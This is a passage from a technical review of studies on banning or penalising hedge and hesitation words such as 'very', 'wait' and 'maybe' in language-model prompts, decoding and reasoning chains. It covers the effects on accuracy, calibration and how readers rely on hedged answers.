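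| Prompt | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, "epistemic calibration" |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, no extra advice | 83.0% | 64.7% |
| No "to be" | 86.7% | 74.5% |
| Six reasoning questions | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| No "to have" | 88.4% | 72.4% |
| No filler words | 89.7% | 77.1% |

Banning "very" and "just" was meant to have no effect, but it helped more than any other ban. On the epistemic questions, it raised accuracy by 12.4 points, compared with 7.7 for banning "to have", which was close to the 7.4 in the earlier study. Asking the model to check its reasoning raised accuracy by 18.5 points. A reader of the earlier study alone could have concluded that the verb "to have" gets in the way of judging evidence, but the results with controls give no reason to single out that verb.

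The earlier loss without "to be" also became a gain of 9.8 points in the larger study. That study tested more models, and its "to be" figure excludes many answers, so the reversal could have more than one cause. Even so, the reversal means that GPT-4o-mini's fall is weak evidence that this ban damages judgement in general.

The overall effects are modest. Jehu-Appiah reports effect sizes as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

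h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The study's scale treats effect sizes below 0.2 as negligible and those from 0.5 to 0.8 as medium. Applying the formula to the figures in the table gives about 0.20 for the filler ban across all tasks. The largest reported effect was 0.52, for the ban on "to have" in ethical dilemmas. All four differences from the plain prompt remained significant after correcting for repeated answers to the same question.

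The average also hides large differences between models. The filler ban raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 58.8% to 83.1%, but the comparison included only 182 of that model's 520 planned answers to the plain prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 14.9 percentage points, Sonnet 4 gained 10.5, Haiku gained 3.2 and GPT-4o gained 1.4, while GPT-4o-mini lost 1.3.

The ranking of the conditions also depends on how the models are weighted. Jehu-Appiah emphasises that accuracy rose most under the rules with the least theoretical importance. If each model gets equal weight, the filler ban still comes first at 89.3%, but the six reasoning questions drop to 82.6%, below the ban on "to be" at 84.1%.

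### Why it is risky to count only obedient answers

The main figures in the larger study include only answers that obeyed the ban. This filter removes answers that use "very" and so can't show what happens without it. It also left the banned conditions with an easier set of questions, because the models broke the ban more often on difficult ones, while the plain prompt kept all of its difficult questions.

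For the filler ban, the bias from leaving out answers that broke the ban was small. Accuracy was 89.0% on all answers and 89.7% on those that followed the ban, which is 6.0 and 6.7 points above the plain prompt. Cohen's h falls to about 0.17 when all answers are included.

The effect of banning "to be" is harder to judge. The software retried any answer that broke the rule, and the main analysis excluded every retried answer. This removed 1,231 of 2,700 answers, leaving 1,469. The study reports 86.7% accuracy for both "all trials" and obedient trials, but both figures describe the same filtered set. On syllogisms, only 70 answers remained, compared with 402 for the plain prompt. Retried answers were more accurate than the others in four models and less accurate in two, so it isn't clear whether the filter raised or lowered the measured accuracy.

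The first version of the program that checked whether answers obeyed the word restrictions wrongly flagged "rather" in "rather than" and "just" in "just as". Only 8 of the 29 flags checked by hand were real violations. Excluding these phrases removed about 70% of all flags.

A hard ban applied during decoding mostly avoids this problem, because the model can't produce the banned words. The bias returns if a developer compares only the unhedged answers from each version. The original version probably gives unhedged answers to the easier questions, while the penalised version also gives them to difficult ones. The developer should compare both versions on every question.

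### Why a trivial ban might help

Jehu-Appiah suggests that a ban improves the model's reasoning by pushing it away from fluent habits and making it monitor its own output. A ban on "very" would then work well because it requires constant attention and little rewriting. Jehu-Appiah proposed this explanation after seeing the results and presents it as a hypothesis to test.

Part of the gain could instead come from the scoring. Sonnet 4's answers to the ethical dilemmas averaged 23.8 headings, bullets and other formatting marks with the plain prompt, and between 9 and 13 with every other prompt. The scoring program looked first for a clearly stated answer and could fall back on the last letter in bold if it found none. It would have more chances to pick the wrong letter in a heavily formatted discussion of options A to D. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would test this conjecture.

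*Decoding-Level Taboo* also gives evidence against the idea that avoiding the usual wording helps in itself. When software forced models away from their usual wording at almost every word, they lost many correct answers. The two kinds of study differ in how much they restrict wording, and also in what the model can do about the ban. A model that reads a ban in its prompt can plan sentences around it, whereas a token penalty comes with no warning and no instruction to monitor its output. Developers should therefore not expect a logit bias on "very" to add 6 points of accuracy.

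### Comparing a hedge ban with a ban on something else

The same reasoning applies to a penalty on hedges. In an invented example, the medicines assistant answers 79% of questions correctly without a penalty, 75% with its hedges blocked, and 76% with unrelated words blocked to the same extent. Of the 4 points lost when hedges are blocked, 3 result from interfering with the text at all, and only 1 is specific to hedges.

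The control can also reveal harm that a comparison with the original assistant alone would miss. Suppose a prompted ban on hedges leaves accuracy unchanged at 79%, while a prompted ban on unrelated words raises it to 84%. Accuracy is then 5 points lower with the hedge ban than with a similar instruction about other words.

The control words have to be unrelated to confidence, so Jehu-Appiah's filler list would not qualify. It includes "somewhat" and "fairly", which weaken a claim, and "definitely" and "certainly", which strengthen one. Sonnet 4's answers to the ethical dilemmas contained slightly fewer hedges under that ban (0.63 per 100 words) than under the plain prompt (0.77).

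The two lists also need to disturb the text by a similar amount. Matching the number and frequency of the words helps but isn't enough, because one word may have a ready synonym while another has none. For hard bans, the developer can check the match by comparing injected surprisal. If blocking the hedges adds 6 bits to a typical answer and blocking the control words adds 1 bit, the control is too weak, and the developer should choose control words that are harder to replace. A test of whether suppressing hedges makes a model overconfident needs a control list matched in this way.

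## Penalising words of hesitation in a model's reasoning

Some experiments penalise "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and similar words in a model's chain of thought, rather than in its answers, to make the model finish sooner. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it for thousands of tokens, and each new check tends to start with one of these words. The same words express doubt, so the experiments also bear on what happens when a model can no longer express doubt in its usual way.

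*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small, compressed model that was asked to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The model correctly worked out 255, then wrote "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?" and kept raising such questions without finishing. The uncompressed version answered in 1,124 tokens.

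### NoWait, a hard ban

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, tested a hard ban on hesitation words, called NoWait. To choose the words, they ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on a set of competition problems, split its reasoning at the paragraph breaks and picked out frequent words. The published list has 17 entries, including "wait", "alternatively", "hmm", "but", "check", "again" and "maybe". For each model, they then searched the vocabulary for every token containing one of these strings, removed false matches by hand (such as "Ohio", which contains "oh"), and set the logits of the remaining tokens to a large negative value.

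"Maybe" is the only ordinary hedge among the 17 words NoWait bans. Most of the others introduce a check or a change of approach, so NoWait mainly tests a ban on words that models use when reconsidering.

On competition mathematics, the ban did little harm. The table gives accuracy without and with the ban, averaged over repeated runs.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
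|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The AIME columns show no clear gain or loss. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so with five runs a change of 2 points amounts to three answers out of 150. The models apparently didn't need these particular words to reason. Skipping the reasoning did much more harm. When Wang and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to do so, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%.

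One reason is that the model still did some checking under the ban. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B under NoWait discarded a false root and tested its solution in both of the original equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. Developers who ban hedges usually hope the behaviour will disappear along with the words, but here it's fortunate that some of the checking remained.

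Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons on still images, by between 0.1 and 7.3 points, although the paper's summary describes the method as preserving the models' usefulness. The largest drop was for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on the EMMA-mini test, from 34.8% to 27.5%, while its output used 60% fewer tokens.

A shorter chain can omit a model's uncertainty without changing its answer. QvQ-72B-Preview was asked how a pendulum's energy changes after someone in a video adds an item to the experiment. Without the ban, it wrote 2,119 tokens, admitted that it didn't know exactly what the person had added, considered several possibilities and chose "Keep same", which is correct. With the ban, it chose the same option after writing 445 tokens. Wang and colleagues present the second chain as more straightforward, but in the published extract the model describes the video from beginning to end and then answers,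 without reasoning about energy or indicating that it lacked information.

Wang and colleagues also report that NoWait fails on the smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, where accuracy fell by over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. They attribute this to the training method. Qwen3-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, while the smaller models were distilled, or trained to imitate another model's reasoning. On this account, a distilled model has learned "wait" as part of the structure of an argument, and its reasoning suffers without it. That may be right, but the distilled models are also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

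### Meta's soft penalty

Lotfi and colleagues at Meta used a soft penalty. They were studying compression, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They found that strong compression makes reasoning worse and longer. One method of 3-bit compression cut the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 85.6% to 47.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its average reasoning grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the model had reached the right answer during its reasoning but did not settle on it. The uncompressed model did this in 19 of 72 wrong answers.

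The words that opened these detours were also among those that compression disturbed most. Lotfi and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The two versions differed most where the compressed one wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least where it wrote digits and mathematical symbols. The differences were largest where the uncompressed model was already unsure which token to write next. (Being unsure of the next word is not the same as being unsure of the answer, since a model can hesitate between "so" and "therefore".)

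They therefore listed 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction, and subtracted the same λ from each token's logit at every step. The list includes "wait", "but", "however", "recheck" and "mistake". It also includes "perhaps", "maybe", "possibly", "might", "could", "uncertain" and "unsure", so it is much closer to a list of hedges than NoWait's list is.

They tried eight values of λ, from 0.5 to 4. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes these penalties stronger than they look. Software normally divides the logits by the temperature just before the softmax, so a penalty of 0.5 applied before that step acts like one of 0.83 and cuts a token's odds by more than half. A developer who copies a λ from a published study should also use that study's temperature, so that the penalty has the same strength.

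The most careful part of the study compares four lists of 50 tokens on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging the results over six compressed versions of the model and five tests of mathematics, coding and science.

| Tokens penalised | Length of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words of hesitation | 12–23% shorter | Held or slightly improved |
| Tokens most disturbed by compression | Shorter at low λ | Fell at higher λ |
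| Random tokens | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Tokens least disturbed by compression | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5 points lower |

Even the weakest penalty on words of hesitation shortened the reasoning by at least 12%. When Lotfi and colleagues instead raised the logits of the same words, reasoning became up to 445% longer and accuracy fell by up to 34 points. Together, these results are good evidence that the words affect how long this model reasons.

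The control lists are less informative than they seem. The random tokens include " goalie", " preseason" and " REUTERS", which a model solving equations would hardly ever write even without a penalty. This list matches the words of hesitation in number but not in frequency, so it isn't a proper placebo. The tokens least disturbed by compression are common, but they are mostly digits and symbols that calculations need. They also include the markers that end the chain of thought and the text. A model penalised for using these markers will keep writing for longer, which may explain much of the 41%.

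The list of tokens most disturbed by compression is a fairer comparison. It shares "Wait", "But" and "maybe" with the hesitation list, but adds "So" and "Therefore", which help a model reach a conclusion. Accuracy fell when the penalty on that list was strong. The choice of words therefore matters, but the results for these lists don't show what a penalty on 50 equally common, unrelated words would have done.

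### How the best setting flatters the results

Lotfi and colleagues then applied the hesitation penalty to five models. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, uncompressed | Length | Accuracy, one 3-bit version | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.5% → 50.7% | −9.2% | 29.0% → 35.2% | −28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5% → 66.7% | −10.0% | 57.3% → 57.5% | −12.0% |
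| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.3% → 62.1% | −5.6% | 46.8% → 47.6% | −12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.7% → 74.1% | −8.5% | 66.7% → 67.4% | −7.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% → 80.7% | −9.6% | 72.9% → 73.7% | −9.6% |

Accuracy rises in every row, but for each configuration the researchers tried eight values of λ and reported the one with the best accuracy. They chose it using the same questions on which they report results, and they made no such selection for the unpenalised model.

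If eight results vary only by chance, the best will be on average about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. For the uncompressed 1.5B model, the standard deviation across the eight settings was 1.6 points, so picking the best setting would produce a gain of roughly 2.3 points even if the penalty had no effect on accuracy. The reported gain was 2.1 points. For the 3-bit version, chance would produce a gain of about 2.4 points, but the reported gain was 6.2, so the penalty very probably did help there.

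The averages for the compressed 1.5B model don't have this problem, because they cover every value of λ, and they also show accuracy holding up. A moderate penalty on these words seems to cause little loss of accuracy and to help a model whose reasoning is badly out of control. The evidence that it makes a healthy model more accurate is weak, and the saving is also smaller for healthy models. The paper's abstract mentions five models and a reduction of 12 to 23%, but that range comes from the compressed versions of the smallest model. Uncompressed models saved between 5.6% and 10.0%.

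The error counts support the researchers' account of the 3-bit 1.5B model. With the penalty, the model found and then abandoned 58 right answers on MATH-500, down from 139, while all other errors rose from 126 to 136. The model therefore made fewer errors overall, but a user will find a wrong number harder to spot than a chain of reasoning that never stops.

The penalty may also have missed its main target. Every token on the published list of penalised tokens begins with a space, so the list omits "Wait" at the start of a line. The unspaced "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" all appear in the study's list of disturbed tokens, which includes only tokens that the model wrote at least 50 times. If the published lists are accurate, the models could still begin a paragraph with "Wait" without being penalised. That would help explain why four distilled models coped with this penalty when Wang and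 colleagues' distilled models coped badly with NoWait, which blocked every variant. The difference between a soft penalty and a hard ban could also explain it.

### What "wait" does in a chain of thought

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, looked at the start of each paragraph of reasoning, where the wording often indicates what the model will do next. In R1-32B, a distilled model from DeepSeek, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% at these points when the final answer was right and 25.8% when it was wrong. "Therefore" was more likely when the answer was right (4.1%) than when it was wrong (1.6%). In QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" followed the same pattern as "Wait", with 7.8% for right answers and 17.8% for wrong ones.

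Harder problems probably produce both more hesitation and more errors, so the higher frequency of "wait" in reasoning that ends in a wrong answer doesn't show that the word causes errors. A person or program reading the reasoning can still treat frequent "wait"s as a reason to check the answer, and a penalty removes some of that warning whether or not the answer improves.

Hwang and colleagues studied what "wait" does in a chain of reasoning by cutting the chain short at many points and measuring the probability the model then gave the correct answer. On problems the model solved, this probability usually jumped at one point instead of climbing steadily. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink, because the model is still looking for a way to the answer, and one after the jump a recall, because the model is going over something it has already found.

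A penalty on "wait" makes both recalls and rethinks less likely. Fewer recalls shorten the reasoning with little loss, which fits the savings that Wang's and Lotfi's teams found, but fewer rethinks could make the model miss the correct answer. The balance varies between models. In R1-32B, a rethink was about four times as likely to come just before a large rise in the probability of the correct answer as in s1.1-32B, which learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples. The s1.1 model also wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, as though it had learned to use the word but not when to use it.

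Hwang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues, which found that thinking tokens coincide with peaks in the reasoning's mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This suggests that something important happens at these points, but not that the word itself is necessary, since the model might write "Checking this again" at the same point instead.

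Hwang and colleagues ran a more direct test by suppressing the words in three models. For each model, they suppressed the five tokens most associated with wrong answers, then the five most associated with right answers, then all ten. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | No suppression | "Wrong-answer" tokens | "Right-answer" tokens | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
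| R1-32B | 81.0% | 77.3% | 80.2% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% |

R1-32B lost 3.7 points without "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If", which counts against NoWait's claim that models can reason just as well without such words. Because R1-32B is a distilled model of the same size as Qwen3-32B, the loss also lends some support to Wang and colleagues' view that training, and not only size, explains the failures. However, "In" and "If" are ordinary words that a mathematical argument needs, so removing them may have caused some of the loss. The QwQ-32B result is even weaker evidence about NoWait, because its five suppressed tokens included "The" and "This" but not "Wait". The s1.1 model lost nothing, which fits the finding that its hesitations helped it less.

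### What happens to calibration

The results so far concern only whether answers are right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Models answered a question, then rated their confidence on a ten-step scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", with each step covering ten percentage points. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated than a similar model without long reasoning, on every measure used. On factual questions, the reasoning models' confidence also became more accurate as their reasoning went on.

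Two of the measures are needed here. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. An ECE of 0.04 means that stated confidence is off by 4 percentage points on average. The other measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it assigns 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, its AUROC is perfect but its ECE is very poor.

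Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning helped by removing one element at a time from finished chains of thought by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They then showed each edited chain to the same model and asked for its answer and confidence. GPT-4.1 did the rewriting for two of the edits. The study used 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

| Chain of thought | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
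|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

The second row comes closest to what a hedge penalty would do. GPT-4.1 deleted or reworded phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" and left the rest of the argument unchanged. Accuracy stayed the same, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from about 4 points to 11 because the model became overconfident.

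At the same time, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved. On TriviaQA, the model now gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were generally wrong. The confidence numbers were too high, so a user who took 65% at face value would be misled. A developer could correct the numbers before showing them to users by measuring how often the answers at each level were right.

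Removing alternatives and backtracking did more damage and made both measures worse. On TriviaQA, the model's ECE was slightly worse than with no reasoning at all, yet its accuracy of 73.1% is the highest in that column. Anyone who tested only accuracy and length would have picked this version, because it was just as accurate with shorter reasoning.

A token penalty would probably have a smaller effect. The editor kept only the steps that supported the final answer, so the model read a one-sided case for it. Under NoWait, Qwen3-32B still noticed and rejected a false root. The experiment also covers only one model and factual questions, on which long reasoning adds little accuracy. Of the 100 supposedly hedge-free chains that the researchers inspected, 9 still contained a hedge or had drifted from the original. Their printed example keeps "Wait, maybe it's from another country".

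When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of finished chains of reasoning to make the models reason for longer, calibration did not reliably improve, so more hesitation is not always better. Calibration seems to depend on whether the model really considers another answer, and the word is only a sign that it might.

### Whether stated confidence follows the reasoning

This account assumes that a model uses its reasoning when it states its confidence. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, question this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B and a version trained further to improve its calibration.

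The researchers searched the models' reasoning for "wait", "actually", "let me recheck" and similar markers. They cut the reasoning off just before each marker, and again at the end of the sentence containing it, and measured the model's confidence in the same answer at both points on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model took its doubts into account, confidence should usually drop. Neither the original model nor the calibrated one showed a systematic drop. Confidence moved by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the calibrated one. In one case, the original model hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

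Confidence fell slightly as the researchers hid up to three quarters of the reasoning from the model, then rose again when they hid all of it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely independent of the reasoning, but some of their own results indicate that the reasoning does affect it, even if a single "wait" doesn't. When they replaced the original model's reasoning with a different version, its confidence shifted noticeably about four times in five. Replacing its description of the image, or the answer itself, changed its confidence less often.

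That weakens the apparent conflict with Yoon and colleagues' results. Yoon and colleagues removed every hedge from a chain at once, while Yang and colleagues looked at one hesitation at a time, and many small effects could add up. The models also differ, since Yoon and colleagues studied a text model with eight times as many parameters. They found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grows with size.

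Both results suggest that a penalty carries risks. If a model's confidence depends on the doubts in its reasoning, as with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, suppressing them could make it overconfident. If it doesn't, as seems to be the case with Qwen3-VL-4B, the stated confidence will stay the same but the reader will no longer see the doubts. In the case with six hesitations, a penalty could have left the reader with only a wrong answer and a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

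### What the penalty studies did not measure

None of the three suppression experiments measured calibration, so they can't show which of these happens. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and length, and Lotfi and colleagues also break down the errors. Hwang and colleagues asked models for their confidence, using the same ten-step scale as Yoon and colleagues, but report only accuracy for the runs in which they suppressed tokens. The claim that a model reasons just as well without "wait" and "maybe" therefore means that it gets about as many answers right. The edited chains show that a model can do so even when its confidence has become much less reliable.

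The developer of the medicines assistant could penalise hesitation in the reasoning by accident. An ordinary logit bias applies to everything the model writes, so if the assistant uses a reasoning model, a penalty on "perhaps" meant for the answers also applies to the chain of thought. The penalty there does nothing for customers who complain about hesitant replies, since they may never see the reasoning. With a downloadable model, custom code can apply the penalty only after the marker that ends the reasoning. The model can then express as much doubt as it needs to before it answers, and the developer only has to consider how the penalty affects hedges in the answer.

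## How much a model's hedges tell the reader

Even if the penalty applies only to the model's answers, the developer still needs to know what readers would lose if the model hedged less. That depends on how much more often the model hedges when it is wrong than when it is right, which the developer can measure by counting the hedged answers in each group.

### Hedges in right and wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) made this count in *Wrong with Confidence* for five downloadable models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one missing a key detail. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked only for accurate and concise answers, so any hedging was the models' default behaviour.

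Two of the researchers marked the answers as right or wrong and sorted their wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between (including plain statements). They left out replies that declined to answer or only asked for clarification. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
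| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedged answers were more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

If a penalty removed every hedge and changed nothing else, the number of wrong answers given without a hedge would rise by a third, from 390 to 518. The error rate among unhedged answers was already 40% and would rise only to 44%, because the models had hedged just 200 of about 1,170 answers.

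These error rates are higher than an ordinary assistant's would be, because half the prompts lacked a detail, some questions came from TruthfulQA, and 14 of the 142 referred to answer options that the models never saw.

### The AUROC of a hedge

AUROC can measure how well hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones, as it did for stated confidence. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is hedged more heavily than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

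Let h_w be the share of wrong answers with a hedge, and h_r the share of right answers with one. If an answer is either hedged or not, there are three possible outcomes:

- Only the wrong answer has a hedge, with probability h_w × (1 − h_r).
- Only the right answer has a hedge, with probability h_r × (1 − h_w).
- Both have one or neither does, which is a tie.

Adding the first probability to half the probability of a tie gives

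AUROC = (1 + h_w − h_r) / 2

For the five models, this is (1 + 0.247 − 0.111) / 2, or 0.57. In 22% of pairs only the wrong answer is hedged, and in 8% only the right one is. In the remaining 70%, both or neither are hedged, so hedging doesn't help the reader choose. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 using all three levels of wording. The slightly lower figure suggests that wrong answers were assertive a little more often than right ones.

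Without hedges, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50, so these models' AUROC would fall by only 0.07. The drop can be much larger. In the invented example, the assistant said "I think" before 18 of its 21 wrong answers and 22 of its 79 right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Banning the phrase would lower it by 0.29.

The figure of 0.57 may be a little low. Sadi and colleagues put weak hedges such as "likely" in a middle category, so a penalty that covered "likely" could remove information they didn't count. The two raters' agreement on wording was at first only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions, they agreed on all 359 answers that both had coded. Ordinary readers don't have those definitions, so they probably disagree about hedges more than the raters' final agreement suggests.

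The average also covers models that hedge at different rates. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, and Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%. Gemma 4's hedges aren't necessarily more informative, because it may also hedge more of its right answers.

### Questions with missing information

The incomplete questions test whether a model hedges when it has good reason to. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of them. On the rest they guessed what the question meant, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

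For these questions, a request for clarification was a far clearer warning than a hedge, but the two may use the same words. One model replied, "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", and asked for more context. A developer who bans "I'm not sure" to make the medicines assistant sound firmer could also make it less likely to ask whether the user means the adult or the children's tablets. Sadi and colleagues didn't test a ban, but anyone who does should count clarification requests separately from hedges.

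### How hedges vary with the model and the prompt

A prompt can make the same model's hedges more informative. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of sentences sounded, and used them to train a small model that gives a sentence a confidence score. They then scored ten models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each model answered with a plain prompt and with one that included an instruction to hedge if unsure. The table shows six of the ten models.

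| Model | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The instruction raised the AUROC of all ten models. With the plain prompt, the wording of six models separated right answers from wrong ones no better, or barely better, than chance, so a penalty on hedges would have deprived their readers of almost no information. With Claude Sonnet 4 and the second prompt, the same penalty could remove useful information. A developer who inherits a system prompt that asks for hedges when the model is unsure should therefore repeat the count with that prompt in place.

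These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.57 above because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence, so their AUROC reflects abstentions as well as hedges. The type of question also matters. GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA with the plain prompt but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, an easier set. The table shows GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and its wording became more informative when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens first.

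Some words that look like hedges describe a risk rather than the model's doubt about its answer. For example, a medicines assistant needs "unlikely" to describe a rare side effect. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models choose such words. They gave each model 100 simulated risk estimates for an event, such as a flood or a severe allergic reaction. The model had to pick one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

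They scored the choices from 0 to 1. A model scored higher when it used stronger terms for higher numbers, and lower when it left some terms unused. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the others scored lower. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40. All nine kept choosing middling terms such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data. Giving them the summary statistics, so they no longer had to calculate these from the 100 numbers, didn't help.

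The certainty scores depend partly on the method. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. The models also chose their words from a fixed list, which an assistant doesn't normally do. Still, the results suggest treating the two kinds of word differently. GPT-5.4's "unlikely" carried information about the risk, which a penalty would remove. Penalising "somewhat uncertain" is much safer when a model uses it for nearly every prediction.

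### How much readers rely on hedged answers

An informative hedge is useful only if it changes what readers do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer depending on its opening phrase.

| Opening | Readers who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
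| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 readers per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the large ones are clear. An open admission of doubt stopped nearly all readers from relying on the answer, while they relied on answers with "most likely" almost as often as on answers with "I'm sure". Blocking "most likely" would therefore change readers' behaviour much less than blocking "I'm not sure".

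In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) used a similar task to compare languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English, each with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". For each question, they chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later.

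Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66.3% of the time in English, 54.5% in French, 61.9% in German and 78.9% in Japanese. The researchers multiplied these rates by the share of strongly worded answers that models got wrong on a multiple-choice exam. In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, so the chance that such an answer was wrong and a reader relied on it was 0.663 × 0.113, or 7.5%. This chance was 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. These are rough estimates because the models' errors and the readers' choices come from different questions.

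Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. When a penalty removes a hedge, it usually leaves a plain statement, so it puts doubtful answers in the form that readers question least.

Readers may learn to ignore a hedge they see everywhere. When Rathi and colleagues required GPT-4o to express a level of confidence, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, far more than in English. Yet participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. The evidence is indirect, though, because the participants already knew the conventions of Japanese and didn't learn them from the model.

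### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether hedges help people make decisions. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told an AI which piece to place, without seeing the AI's board. The AI often chose the wrong piece. The researchers had 210 people read the recorded conversations and decide after each of the AI's messages whether to accept the move or question it.

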